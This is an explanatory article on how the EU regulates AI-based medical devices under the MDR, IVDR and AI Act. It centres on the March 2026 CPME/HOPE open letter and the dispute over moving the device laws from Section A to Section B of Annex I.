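# The call by European doctors and hospitals to keep AI medical devices under the AI Act

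## How does the EU regulate medical devices that contain AI?

The *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026) asked EU lawmakers to keep AI in medical devices under the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Two European health associations made this request on 10 March 2026: the Standing Committee of European Doctors, known as CPME, and HOPE, the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation. Manufacturers' associations wanted the EU to regulate these products through its medical device laws alone. Lawmakers kept the devices under the Act when they amended it that July, but by December 2026 a pending reform of the medical device laws had reopened the question.

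The EU regulates all medical devices, with or without AI, under two 2017 regulations, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) (together, "the device laws"). The newer AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI in every sector, from recruitment to lifts, and sets duties according to risk.

### What counts as a medical device

Under the MDR, a medical device is any instrument, implant, software, material or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. Medical purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting and treating disease, compensating for a disability, and replacing part of the body. Medicines are excluded because they work mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means. The IVDR covers in vitro diagnostics, which are products for examining specimens from the human body, such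 as blood or tissue. The MDR therefore applies to pacemakers and to software that looks for tumours in CT scans, while the IVDR applies to HIV tests and to software that looks for tumours in images of biopsied tissue.

In law, a product's "intended purpose" is the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. Two identical programs can therefore differ in legal status. A watch app sold as a fitness aid is not a medical device, but the same app is one if the company sells it to detect an irregular heartbeat.

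The MDR's definition of a medical device includes software, so a program can be a device without any hardware of its own. General-purpose software is not covered, even when a hospital uses it. If a developer sells a chatbot without medical claims, the device laws therefore normally don't apply to it, even when a doctor asks it about a patient. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, also place ambient scribes, which turn a spoken consultation into written notes, outside the current MDR. That conclusion would not apply to a scribe whose maker advertised it as suggesting diagnoses.

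### Risk classes, notified bodies and the CE mark

Manufacturers assign each device to a risk class using rules in the annexes to the device laws. The MDR and the IVDR each have four classes, ordered from lowest to highest risk.

| Class | Typical products | Does a notified body take part before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR I | Wheelchairs, spectacles | No, except for sterile devices, measuring devices and reusable surgical instruments |
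| MDR IIa | Hearing aids | Yes |
| MDR IIb | Ventilators, infusion pumps | Yes |
| MDR III | Pacemakers, artificial heart valves | Yes |
| IVDR A | Specimen containers, laboratory analysers | No, unless the product is sterile |
| IVDR B | Pregnancy self-tests | Yes |
| IVDR C | Genetic tests, tests for cancer | Yes |
| IVDR D | Tests that screen donated blood for HIV | Yes |

Rule 11 of the MDR, which covers software, is the most important rule for AI. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is also class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software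 is class I. Most AI devices are therefore in class IIa or higher under the MDR, or class B or higher under the IVDR, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

A device's class determines who checks it. Each device goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the legal requirements. For most class I devices, the manufacturer does this alone. For riskier devices, a notified body must take part. This is an independent organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a member state has designated for the task and that the manufacturer pays. No central EU agency approves devices the way the European Commission authorises many medicines.

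The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, making and monitoring its products. It also inspects premises and reviews the technical documentation, which includes the design, risk analysis, test results and clinical evaluation. In the clinical evaluation, the manufacturer gathers evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed. The notified body reviews the documentation of every class III device, but only a sample for class IIa and most of class IIb. If satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to five years.

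The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the device and may sell it throughout the EU. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the device complies with the law. If a notified body took part, its four-digit number appears next to the mark.

Checks continue after a device goes on sale. The manufacturer must collect and analyse data on how the device performs in use, and act on what it finds. It must generally report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, within 10 if a patient has died or suffered an unexpected and serious decline in health, and within two if the incident threatens public health. For devices that need a certificate, the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. National authorities can order a dangerous device off the market.

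### The AI Act's levels of risk

The AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system: a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Chakraborty and Setty illustrate the range with three devices: a wearable that warns its user of possible high blood pressure, a program that recommends that a radiologist review a lesion on a CT scan, and an insulin pump that adjusts the dose by itself. The Act's recitals explain that software that only executes rules written by people falls outside the definition.

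The Act bans a few uses of AI outright. Among the uses it allows, high-risk systems carry the strictest duties. Systems that converse with people or generate content have transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with a machine, and a high-risk system can have these duties too. Most other software, such as a program that books appointments, has few obligations.

The AI Act's bans seldom apply to medicine. The Article 5 ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and educational institutions, with an exception for medical and safety reasons, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Chakraborty and Setty are therefore mistaken when they give emotion recognition in healthcare settings as an example of a banned use. The ban does not cover a psychiatric device that reads patients' emotions,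 though it could apply to a hospital that monitored its nurses' moods.

### When a device is a high-risk AI system

AI devices usually become high-risk by meeting both conditions in Article 6(1) of the AI Act. First, the AI system must itself be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, which include both device laws, or be a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require a third party to assess the product before sale. For medical devices, the third party is a notified body.

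Diagnostic software sold on its own meets the first condition because the software is itself the device. AI inside a larger device is harder to classify, because the manufacturer has to work out whether it is a safety component. It is one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) defines failure broadly, to include false negatives, a gradual loss of performance and late responses, but the danger must be more than theoretical. An algorithm that detects a blocked line in an infusion pump would qualify because of its purpose, while one that reduces a scanner's electricity use normally would not.

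The Digital Omnibus on AI (the AI omnibus), in force since 27 July 2026, added a version of this distinction to Article 6. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, expects the change to exempt purely ancillary features from the high-risk rules. The change does little for makers of diagnostic software, because their products qualify as devices, not components.

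The second condition excludes devices that manufacturers certify themselves, mainly ordinary class I devices under the MDR and non-sterile class A products under the IVDR. An app that calculates fertile days to help a couple conceive is a standard example of class I software. The condition can also exclude AI that could clearly cause harm. If an AI system steered a powered wheelchair, its failure could injure someone, so it would be a safety component. But because a wheelchair is normally a class I device that no notified body examines, Article 6(1) would not make the system high-risk.

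Draft joint guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, the committee of national device authorities, listed some class I devices among those that meet the second condition, including sterile devices, measuring devices and reusable surgical instruments (MDCG, 2025). The draft would thus make AI in a sterile class I device high-risk, even though the notified body checks only the aspects of the device that concern sterility.

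A program that is not high-risk under Article 6(1) could still be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses that qualify whether or not a notified body is involved. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients.

A device's class under the MDR or IVDR determines whether its AI is high-risk under the AI Act. High-risk status does not move the device into a higher class, however, according to MDCG guidance cited by Hogan Lovells, another law firm. The MDR and IVDR each have four classes of increasing scrutiny, while the AI Act has a single high-risk level, so a class IIa program that flags scans for review faces the same list of requirements as a class III system on which a patient's life depends. How much a provider must do to meet those requirements varies, because the Act ties compliance to the system's intended purpose.

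### What the high-risk rules require

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. For a medical device, this is usually the manufacturer, but a hospital that builds a system for its own wards can also be a provider. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system professionally, here usually a hospital or practice. Chakraborty and Setty point out that this term differs from "user" in the MDR. The user is the individual who operates the device, such as a radiographer, while the deployer can be the entire hospital. A patient who uses an app at home is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

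The high-risk requirements stand in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Article 8 contains the general duty to comply, and the others give it content:

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider must identify, evaluate and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life.
- Data (Article 10): the provider must develop the system with data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must examine them for bias.
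- Documentation (Article 11): the provider must write a technical file before sale, and keep it up to date, so that authorities and notified bodies can check compliance.
- Logging (Article 12): the system must record events automatically, so that people can trace how it has functioned.
- Transparency (Article 13): the provider must make the output interpretable for deployers and supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, limits and known risks.
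- Human oversight (Article 14): the provider must design the system so that a person can monitor it, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the system must perform consistently at an appropriate level and withstand errors and attacks, including attempts to corrupt its training data.

None of these articles sets a numerical threshold. A provider has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and use "sufficiently representative" data. What those terms mean for a particular product, such as a program that reads mammograms, depends on technical standards and the judgement of notified bodies. The standards are late, and lawmakers cited that delay, together with slow preparation by national authorities, as their reason for postponing the high-risk rules in 2026.

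### How the two sets of rules fit together

As of December 2026, the AI Act and the EU's two medical device laws all cover medical devices that contain AI, and the AI Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI omnibus as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, set that date. It also kept both device laws in Section A of Annex I, the list of product laws to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, and moved only machinery out. Overviews written before the amendment, such as *AI based medical devices* (Shaverdov, Volkwein and Grau, 2026), give the earlier date of 2 August 2027.

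A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. But systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

A manufacturer goes through a single conformity assessment under the MDR or IVDR, in which the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements. The manufacturer draws up one technical file for both laws and may add the AI Act's risk and quality procedures to its existing ones. The authorities that already oversee medical devices can also supervise AI devices after they are sold, as they would under a German draft law described by Shaverdov and colleagues.

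The arrangement depends on notified bodies that understand AI as well as medical devices. A body designated under the device laws may assess the AI requirements for now, if the authorities checked its independence and competence against the AI Act's criteria when they designated it. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties begin.

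## What did the doctors and hospitals ask for, and for whom do they speak?

In their open letter of 10 March 2026 (the March letter), CPME and HOPE asked EU legislators to keep medical devices and in vitro diagnostics within the scope of the AI Act, and to apply the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15 to them. The second request matters more. The change they opposed would move the device laws to Section B of Annex I, a list of product laws to which only a few articles of the Act apply. AI devices would then formally remain within the Act's scope but not have to meet the high-risk requirements, as Sofia Palmieri and Henrik Nolte explain in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?* (2026).

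The two associations, CPME and HOPE, wrote that their approach would preserve the "integrity and primacy" of the device laws, the MDR and IVDR, with the AI Act as a complement. They did not define "primacy", but in practice they were defending the existing arrangement, in which AI devices must meet both sets of rules but go through a single assessment.

### Why the letter went to the AI omnibus negotiators

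CPME and HOPE addressed the letter to members of the European Parliament and the national officials in the Council's working party on telecommunications and the information society. They also addressed it to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection. They did not include Olivér Várhelyi, the health commissioner, although a broader coalition's letter that July, CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), did.

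His absence is surprising, because the plan to move the devices came from his department. On 19 November 2025 the Commission's digital department proposed the AI omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk rules and make them easier to apply, but keep medical devices subject to them. On 16 December the Commission's health department proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023 (the device reform). Article 4 of that proposal would move both laws to Section B.

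The body of the March letter mentions neither proposal. CPME's *European Doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices* (2026), a press release of the same day, tied the doctors' call to the intensifying talks on the AI omnibus. The omnibus was a sensible place to intervene because it amended the AI Act, which includes Annex I, so its negotiators could move the device laws without waiting for the device reform. There was already pressure for a move. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science, told Medical Device Network that many stakeholders had argued that the rules for AI devices belonged directly in the MDR and IVDR.

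Manufacturers were lobbying the omnibus negotiators too. Three days after the March letter, the device makers' association MedTech Europe posted the *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus* (2026), which it had signed with the technology association DigitalEurope and 44 other associations. The omnibus also moved faster than the device reform. Lawmakers agreed on it in May 2026, while the device reform was still pending in December. But success in the omnibus could only be provisional, since any later EU law can amend Annex I again.

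### The five reasons

CPME and HOPE put legal clarity first. They say the AI Act spells out what a notified body must examine before it certifies a high-risk AI device, so manufacturers know which requirements they face, and hospitals, which have their own duties as deployers, also gain legal certainty. Without the Act, they argue, each notified body would decide for itself how to assess AI, and member states might start to pass their own laws.

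The gain in clarity is partial, because notified bodies could still reach different conclusions until the delayed technical standards arrive. The worry about national laws seems weaker, because the MDR and IVDR already apply directly in every member state.

CPME and HOPE also argue that AI medical devices pose risks "not explicitly addressed" in the device laws. They list bias, declining model performance, unrepresentative data, and problems in training and validation, any of which could lead to unsafe clinical decisions. They rely on joint guidance from June 2025 by the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, the committee through which member states coordinate on the AI Act. Palmieri and Nolte read that guidance the same way.

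The word "explicitly" matters because a general duty to reduce risk can cover a hazard that the law never names. Whether the MDR's general duties do so is a separate dispute. The trade outlet ICT&health went further than the two associations when it reported, in *CPME: Maintain Strict AI Regulations for Medical Software* (2026), that they believed the device laws "fall short" for modern AI. CPME and HOPE wrote that the laws "were not designed for adaptive, data-driven systems".

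They write that large language models, their example, can be "constantly trained, tuned and influenced by prompting", whereas the production of a drug or a device is deterministic and reproducible. This treats two separate problems as one. Training and tuning change the model itself, and a manufacturer can choose to freeze the model before certification. A prompt changes only what the model produces on that occasion. A ban on updates would not solve this second problem, because prompts still affect the output of a model that is never updated.

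The third reason is that the high-risk requirements fit into existing procedures. CPME and HOPE point out that the notified bodies that assess medical devices would also assess their AI, and they cite Article 8(2) of the AI Act for this. That rule is actually in Article 43(3), while Article 8(2) concerns the manufacturer's tests and documents. CPME and HOPE are still right that the same bodies would assess both, but this leaves open how much extra work the single assessment involves.

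CPME and HOPE want developers to train healthcare AI on validated datasets "specifically tailored to healthcare", because unvalidated content could introduce false information into clinical decisions. They also want manufacturers to be open about the technology and the training data. The AI Act only partly supports them, since Article 10's data rules do not require developers to use only medical datasets.

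They also mention communication between machines, automated retrieval of information, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. They argue that the device laws don't address these developments and that the AI Act was designed for such future risks. Eleven days later, CPME was less confident in the Act. Its *Proposed amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) asked lawmakers to add "autonomous actions and operations" to the definition of an AI system, arguing that the current definition covers outputs but leaves out agents.

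CPME can't easily present agents as a reason for keeping devices under the Act while also holding that the Act doesn't cover agents. Its March letter was probably more accurate than its amendments, since the definition gives only examples of outputs and already includes decisions that influence "physical or virtual environments".

The last reason is trust. Doctors will be slow to adopt AI, CPME and HOPE argue, if the many products on the market are not "duly certified". They want notified bodies to evaluate five things:

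- the design of human oversight
- the quality of the datasets
- the method used to validate the model
- the plan for monitoring its performance
- its automatic logs, which could matter in a dispute over liability

CPME and HOPE cite no data to show that certification under the AI Act would increase uptake. Their description of the problem also needs qualifying, because AI devices in class IIa and above need a notified body's certificate under the MDR whatever happens to the AI Act. Moving these devices to Section B would reduce what the notified body checks but would not leave them uncertified. Keeping devices in Section A also does little about the apps that no notified body examines, because most of those are not high-risk under Article 6(1).

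### Whom CPME and HOPE represent

CPME consists of 36 national medical associations, which together represent more than 1.7 million doctors. HOPE has 37 members, according to the March letter. They include national associations of public and private hospitals, and bodies that own hospitals, such as national health services and federations of local and regional authorities. HOPE has members from all 27 EU states, and organisations from the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Serbia are observers.

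CPME's member associations represent 1.7 million doctors, but this does not mean that those doctors endorsed the letter. CPME and HOPE cite no survey of what doctors or hospital managers think about the AI Act. They speak as representative bodies. National associations send delegates to CPME, and its General Assembly adopted the amendments that followed the letter.

Both associations also have interests at stake. Hospitals buy AI devices and have to deal with their failures, so they benefit from rules that make manufacturers test products and disclose their limits. Doctors want to avoid blame for errors they could not have detected. These interests don't weaken the argument, but they help explain why the letter focuses on the manufacturer's duties and mentions the deployer's only briefly. In a February submission to the Commission, HOPE (2026) wrote that requests for simplification came mainly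 from technology companies, while hospital staff, healthcare workers and patients would deal with the consequences.

### Their earlier positions

The argument about trust goes back to CPME's November 2024 policy, *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, in which CPME tried to explain why so few doctors used AI. It cited the lack of third-party certification for most products and doubts about the origin and quality of training data. It also cited the cost of equipment and specialist staff, the time new technology takes away from patients, and the difficulty of spreading any technology across complex healthcare organisations.

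CPME also listed the AI Act's new obligations for deployers of high-risk systems among the possible causes of low uptake. This is awkward for the March letter because it implies that the Act could discourage hospitals from using AI as well as encourage them. In response, CPME asked in 2024 for more help with those obligations, including clear instructions for use, training during working hours and a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must carry out. It also wanted the instructions to explain to doctors which aspects of a system change over time and how people can control the change.

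CPME first objected to the move to Section B on 12 February 2026, in its *Feedback to Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). It warned that under the device reform, safeguards such as human oversight under Article 14 would not apply to medical devices. But it accepted a delay of the high-risk rules for products such as medical devices, provided that the date was fixed at 2 August 2028, the date lawmakers later adopted. It also welcomed a simpler procedure for designating notified bodies.

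HOPE conceded more in its February submission to the "Digital Fitness Check", a Commission review of whether the EU's digital laws work well together. It agreed that in healthcare each new law adds "similar and overlapping legal obligations", and gave the interplay between the AI Act and the device laws as an example. It reported that both hospitals and technology providers expected more time-consuming bureaucracy, and it supported removing duplicate duties if existing protections were kept. HOPE was one of the two signatories of the March letter only weeks later, but the letter's assurance that the requirements "integrate into existing procedures" leaves out this concern.

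HOPE nevertheless considered it too early to loosen the rules. It argued that claims about the combined burden of the EU's digital laws were "largely speculative rather than empirical" because the EU had not yet fully applied those laws in healthcare. That is a fair objection to manufacturers' forecasts, but it applies equally to the benefits that CPME and HOPE expect. The high-risk requirements do not take effect for medical devices until 2028, so nobody has yet observed their effect on patients.

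### CPME's amendments and the "move fast" statement

After the March letter, which dealt with the principle, CPME proposed changes to the legal text in two sets of amendments dated 21 March 2026. In the set for the AI omnibus, CPME asked lawmakers to keep the device laws in Section A, but most of the 12 amendments concerned AI in general. For example, CPME wanted to keep the duty on providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI, and to require some providers and deployers to appoint an "AI officer", a role modelled on the data protection officer.

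In one of these amendments, CPME proposed that the Commission be required to adopt common specifications, which are binding technical rules, by 2 December 2027 if the conditions for them were met, chiefly that the official standards were not yet available. The existing text only allows the Commission to do so. The amendment bears directly on the claim that the AI Act brings clarity, because a deadline would have given notified bodies something firmer to apply than phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy".

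In the other set, *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026), CPME asked lawmakers to delete Article 4 of the device reform, which would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B, and the passage in Recital 23 that justifies the move. The Commission argues there that applying the AI Act and the device laws in parallel could create overlapping requirements and "stifle innovation". CPME replied that Article 8(2) of the AI Act already provides for simplification and that further guidance could help manufacturers without a change in the law. It welcomed the recital's clarification that notified bodies assessing high-risk AI in devices should meet the AI-specific criteria of the AI Act.

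CPME announced both sets on 25 March in *‘Move fast and break things’ must not endanger patient safety* (2026). CPME's president, Ole Johan Bakke, said the technology sector's "move fast and break things" philosophy had no place in medical innovation. He acknowledged that Europe needs to be competitive, but warned that harm to patients and public trust would hold back the use of AI. He also criticised the speed of the omnibus talks, which he said risked becoming "reckless and undemocratic deregulation" without proper scrutiny from ethicists and healthcare professionals.

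In the same press release, Christian Lovis, CPME's rapporteur on AI, distinguished image recognition from generative AI, which he said needs tailored rules such as human oversight because it may give different results for the same prompt. This point is more precise than the March letter's comparison with drug production. His example of generative AI, the medical scribe, is less helpful, because keeping devices in Section A would not make ambient scribes high-risk if Chakraborty and Setty are right that they fall outside the current MDR.

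CPME continued the campaign with other groups. On 8 April it signed a civil society letter with consumer groups, hospitals, academics and conformity assessment bodies (CPME, 2026), and it then signed the July coalition letter.

### Do other clinicians agree?

No national medical association appears to have campaigned for removing the safeguards, but clinicians differ on which law should contain the rules and which products need them. The most detailed alternative comes from the German Medical Association (2026), the umbrella organisation of Germany's medical chambers and a member of CPME. It called for changes to the MDR in 2022, and in a position paper of 9 July 2026 it supported the general aims of the device reform. On AI, it asked lawmakers either to delete the move to Section B or to write the high-risk requirements into the MDR in full, together with the deployer's duties under Article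 26 of the AI Act.

CPME had not proposed the second option in March. It reflects the German doctors' greater concern for the content of the rules than for which law contains them. They also say more about the deployer than the March letter did. The German Medical Association observes that the MDR has no concept of a deployer, so the move would remove the hospital's duties to assign human oversight, control input data, and monitor and report incidents. The association argues that physicians must be able to supervise every part of diagnosis and treatment, including a machine learning system's recommendations, because they are responsible for all of it.

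The Commission plans to fill the gap left by the AI Act through delegated and implementing acts, detailed rules that it adopts later under powers that a law gives it. The German doctors object that human oversight is too important to leave to such acts and belongs in the regulation itself. EU treaty law gives them some support, because the legislature may not delegate the essential elements of a law.

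They also object that the proposal would only require the Commission to "take into account" the high-risk requirements when it writes these acts, which would let it weaken those requirements. The association would replace the phrase with "include" and add an explicit reference to human oversight and deployers' duties. If lawmakers go ahead with the move anyway, it asks them to delay it until the replacement rules are in force, so that one set of rules always covers patients.

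Specialist societies, whose members often depend on software, have been more sympathetic to simplification. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM) complained in June 2026 that certification of medical software was too complex, slow and expensive. Its *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) welcomed lighter rules for "lower-risk AI that is deterministic and therefore more predictable", but argued that generative AI needs a more comprehensive assessment than the MDR provides. The association's proposed amendments (EANM, 2026) include a recital on AI that changes after its conformity assessment and may therefore need additional safeguards.

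Determinism is a poor guide to risk, which weakens this otherwise attractive middle position. A program that always gives the same answer for the same scan can still be wrong for a group of patients its developers left out of the training data. Moreover, a recital helps courts and authorities interpret a law but imposes no duty by itself.

Other societies supported reform without clearly taking a side on Section B. The European Society of Radiology (ESR) welcomed the Commission's AI omnibus in March, with reservations about the safe use of AI in medical imaging. The Commission's version kept devices under the high-risk rules, so the ESR was not endorsing their removal from those rules by welcoming it. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) welcomed the device reform in April as "a vital step" towards balancing safe access with innovation. Its main points concerned clinical expertise, transparency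 and device shortages.

The clearest break came in October 2026, when the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) signed a joint statement with five industry associations asking for a single regulatory pathway. Quotidiano Sanità's *Dispositivi medici con AI. Sei organizzazioni europee chiedono un unico percorso regolatorio* (2026) lists the five as COCIR, DigitalEurope, EFPIA, EUCOPE and MedTech Europe, which represent makers of medical imaging equipment, digital technology, medicines and medical devices. ESTRO, the only clinical society to sign, represents medical physicists and radiation therapists as well as doctors, and its members use software that outlines tumours and plans radiation doses.

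The signatories asked Parliament and the Council for a single regulatory route, with the AI Act's requirements built into the device laws, as reported in Redacción Médica's *La industria europea pide una vía regulatoria única para la IA sanitaria* (2026). ESTRO, which signed, therefore disagrees with CPME over which law should apply, but its signature does not show that radiotherapy specialists reject human oversight or checks for bias. The statement resembles the German Medical Association's second option in where it would place the rules, but the Association would accept a transfer only if the MDR took over the high-risk requirements and the deployer's duties in full.

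## What would change if devices moved from Section A to Section B?

Manufacturers want a single regulatory route, which would require a change in the law. One such change is the move to Section B in the European Commission's device reform, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the reform will be the main forum for settling how the AI Act and the device laws fit together.

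One example is software that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans. Nodules are small growths, most of them harmless, but some are early cancers. A radiologist then decides whether the patient needs another scan, a biopsy or nothing. The software's maker sells it for diagnosis, so it is itself a medical device. Under Rule 11 of the MDR it would probably be in class IIb, because a wrong result could lead to unnecessary surgery or delay the treatment of a tumour. A cautious assessor might choose class III, since a missed lung cancer can be fatal. A notified body has to take part in either case, so the software meets both conditions in Article 6(1) of the AI Act and is a high-risk AI system.

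### The changes to the legal text

Article 4 of the proposal, as reproduced in CPME's March amendments, deletes points 11 and 12 of Section A, the entries for the MDR and IVDR, and adds the two laws to Section B as points 21 and 22. Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act keep their wording. The nodule program would still be high-risk under Article 6(1), because that article refers to the whole of Annex I. The practical effect comes from Article 2(2), which restricts how the Act applies to products under Section B laws.

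The Commission's reason for the move, given in Recital 23, is to prevent overlapping requirements. ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, argued in the German digital health magazine E-HEALTH-COM (2026) that the MDR would then describe the whole conformity assessment for AI devices, which should prevent contradictions and double regulation. But manufacturers already go through a single assessment under Section A, and the move would reduce the number of requirements it covers.

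The proposal also amends the device laws. Article 1(5)(b) adds two paragraphs to Article 5 of the MDR, and Article 2(5)(b) makes the corresponding change to the IVDR. The new paragraphs let the Commission write AI requirements into the device laws later, but contain none themselves.

Recital 23 keeps the AI Act's criteria for notified bodies, so the body that examines the nodule program would need expertise in AI even while the MDR had no AI-specific requirements.

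### What Article 2(2) would leave in force

The AI omnibus amended Article 2(2) in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new wording. For high-risk systems related to products under Section B laws, "only Article 6(1), Article 60a, Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". Articles 57 to 59 apply as well, but only to the extent that the product law has integrated the high-risk requirements. These provisions do the following:

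- Article 6(1) classifies the system as high-risk.
- Article 60a lets member states allow tests in real-world conditions, if they first adopt a framework for them.
- Articles 102 to 109 amend other product laws, on vehicles, marine equipment, railways and aviation. They do not amend the MDR or IVDR.
- Article 110 brings the AI Act under the EU directive on collective lawsuits by consumers.
- Article 111 contains transitional rules for systems already on sale.
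- Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act periodically.
- Articles 57 to 59 concern regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision.

None of these would oblige the maker of the nodule program to examine its data for bias, build in automatic logs or design human oversight. The real-world tests under Article 60a are meant to check whether a system conforms with Articles 8 to 15, according to Recital 27 of the adopted *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), but those articles would not bind the system under Section B.

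The rest of the Act would no longer apply to high-risk devices. Besides Articles 8 to 15, manufacturers would no longer be bound by the Act's rules on quality management and on monitoring a system after sale, although the MDR has its own versions of both. Notified bodies would lose the access the Act gives them to training and test data and, as a last resort, to the trained model. Hospitals would no longer have duties as deployers, because Article 2(2) limits which parts of the Act apply to the system as a whole, not just to its manufacturer.

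The nodule program is not currently subject to EU database registration or the fundamental rights assessment, so the move would not change either. Both duties apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III, not to devices that are high-risk only through Article 6(1).

### Would the bans and transparency duties go too?

The list in Article 2(2) omits Article 5, which contains the AI Act's bans, and Article 50, which contains its transparency duties. On a literal reading, neither would apply to a high-risk medical device under Section B.

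This hardly matters for the nodule program, which does not talk to patients and does nothing that the Act bans, but it would matter for a chatbot that treats depression. A chatbot sold as a treatment is a medical device, and it would be high-risk if its class required a notified body. Under Section A, the provider must make sure that patients know they are talking to a machine. Under Section B, the AI Act would no longer require this for the medical chatbot, though it would still require it for a wellness chatbot sold without medical claims. The ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities would also no longer cover the medical chatbot.

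There is a reasonable case against reading Article 2(2) literally. Article 5 bans certain practices whatever the product's risk level, and lawmakers can hardly have wanted to permit a banned practice because it came inside a regulated device. Recital 27 of the omnibus also uses softer wording, describing Section B systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. But recital 23 of the device reform would limit the Act to "those provisions referred to in Article 2(2)", which supports the literal reading.

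Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes the move as exempting AI devices from most of the Act's requirements, citing Article 2(2), but does not discuss the bans separately, so it does not resolve the point. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding Articles 5 and 50 to the list.

The exemption has limits even when read literally. Article 2(2) concerns AI systems, so a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model to a device manufacturer would keep its own duties under the Act. Devices that are not high-risk would also stay under the Act's ordinary rules.

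The effect on software for triaging emergency patients is less clear, because Annex III makes it high-risk by a separate route. A triage program that needed no notified body would remain fully under the Act. If it did need one, it would be high-risk by both routes, and it is unclear from Article 2(2) whether the exemption would cover all the duties that apply to it. The omnibus deals with this overlap only for Section A, where the provider follows the conformity assessment in the product law.

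### How AI requirements could return

The Commission would have three ways to put AI requirements into the MDR:

- **Delegated acts.** A new Article 5(7) would let the Commission amend Annex I of the MDR, which contains the general safety and performance requirements for all devices. It could do so to reflect scientific progress or international developments, or to add requirements for "emerging risks or technologies". Parliament or the Council could block such an act, normally within three months.
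- **Implementing acts.** Under the existing Article 5(6), the Commission can settle how Annex I applies in practice, so that all member states apply it in the same way. A committee of national representatives votes on the draft.
- **Common specifications.** Under Article 9, the Commission can adopt detailed technical rules. Manufacturers must follow them unless they can justify another solution that is at least equally safe and effective.

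A new Article 5(8) requires the Commission to "take into account" the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act when it uses any of the three for high-risk AI devices.

The duty to "take into account" Articles 8 to 15 is weak. The Commission would have to consider them and should be able to explain why it departed from them, but it would not have to copy them. It could, for example, require the maker of the nodule program to test for bias without requiring automatic logging. The proposal uses a stronger phrase elsewhere, saying that national authorities must give "utmost consideration" to an expert panel's opinion on whether a product is a medical device. The German Medical Association prefers the word "include", which would leave the Commission much less discretion.

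The duty would also arise only if the Commission decided to act. Article 5(7) gives it the power to act, and recital 23 says it "may" use its powers "where needed". Neither new paragraph sets a deadline. Recital 27 of the omnibus states that Section B laws will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but a recital cannot bind the Commission to a date.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes the proposal as embedding AI-specific requirements in the device laws, but the new paragraphs only allow the European Commission to do so. In the Commission's own summary of its changes to Annex I, the only clear overlap with the high-risk requirements is an explicit mention of cybersecurity.

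The Commission could not restore everything by these means, even if it wanted to. Article 5(8) refers only to Section 2 of Chapter III, and the deployer's duties are in Section 3. Annex I of the MDR sets requirements for devices, so it is also poorly suited to rules on how hospitals should supervise them. Lawmakers themselves would probably have to write those duties into the regulation, as the German doctors asked.

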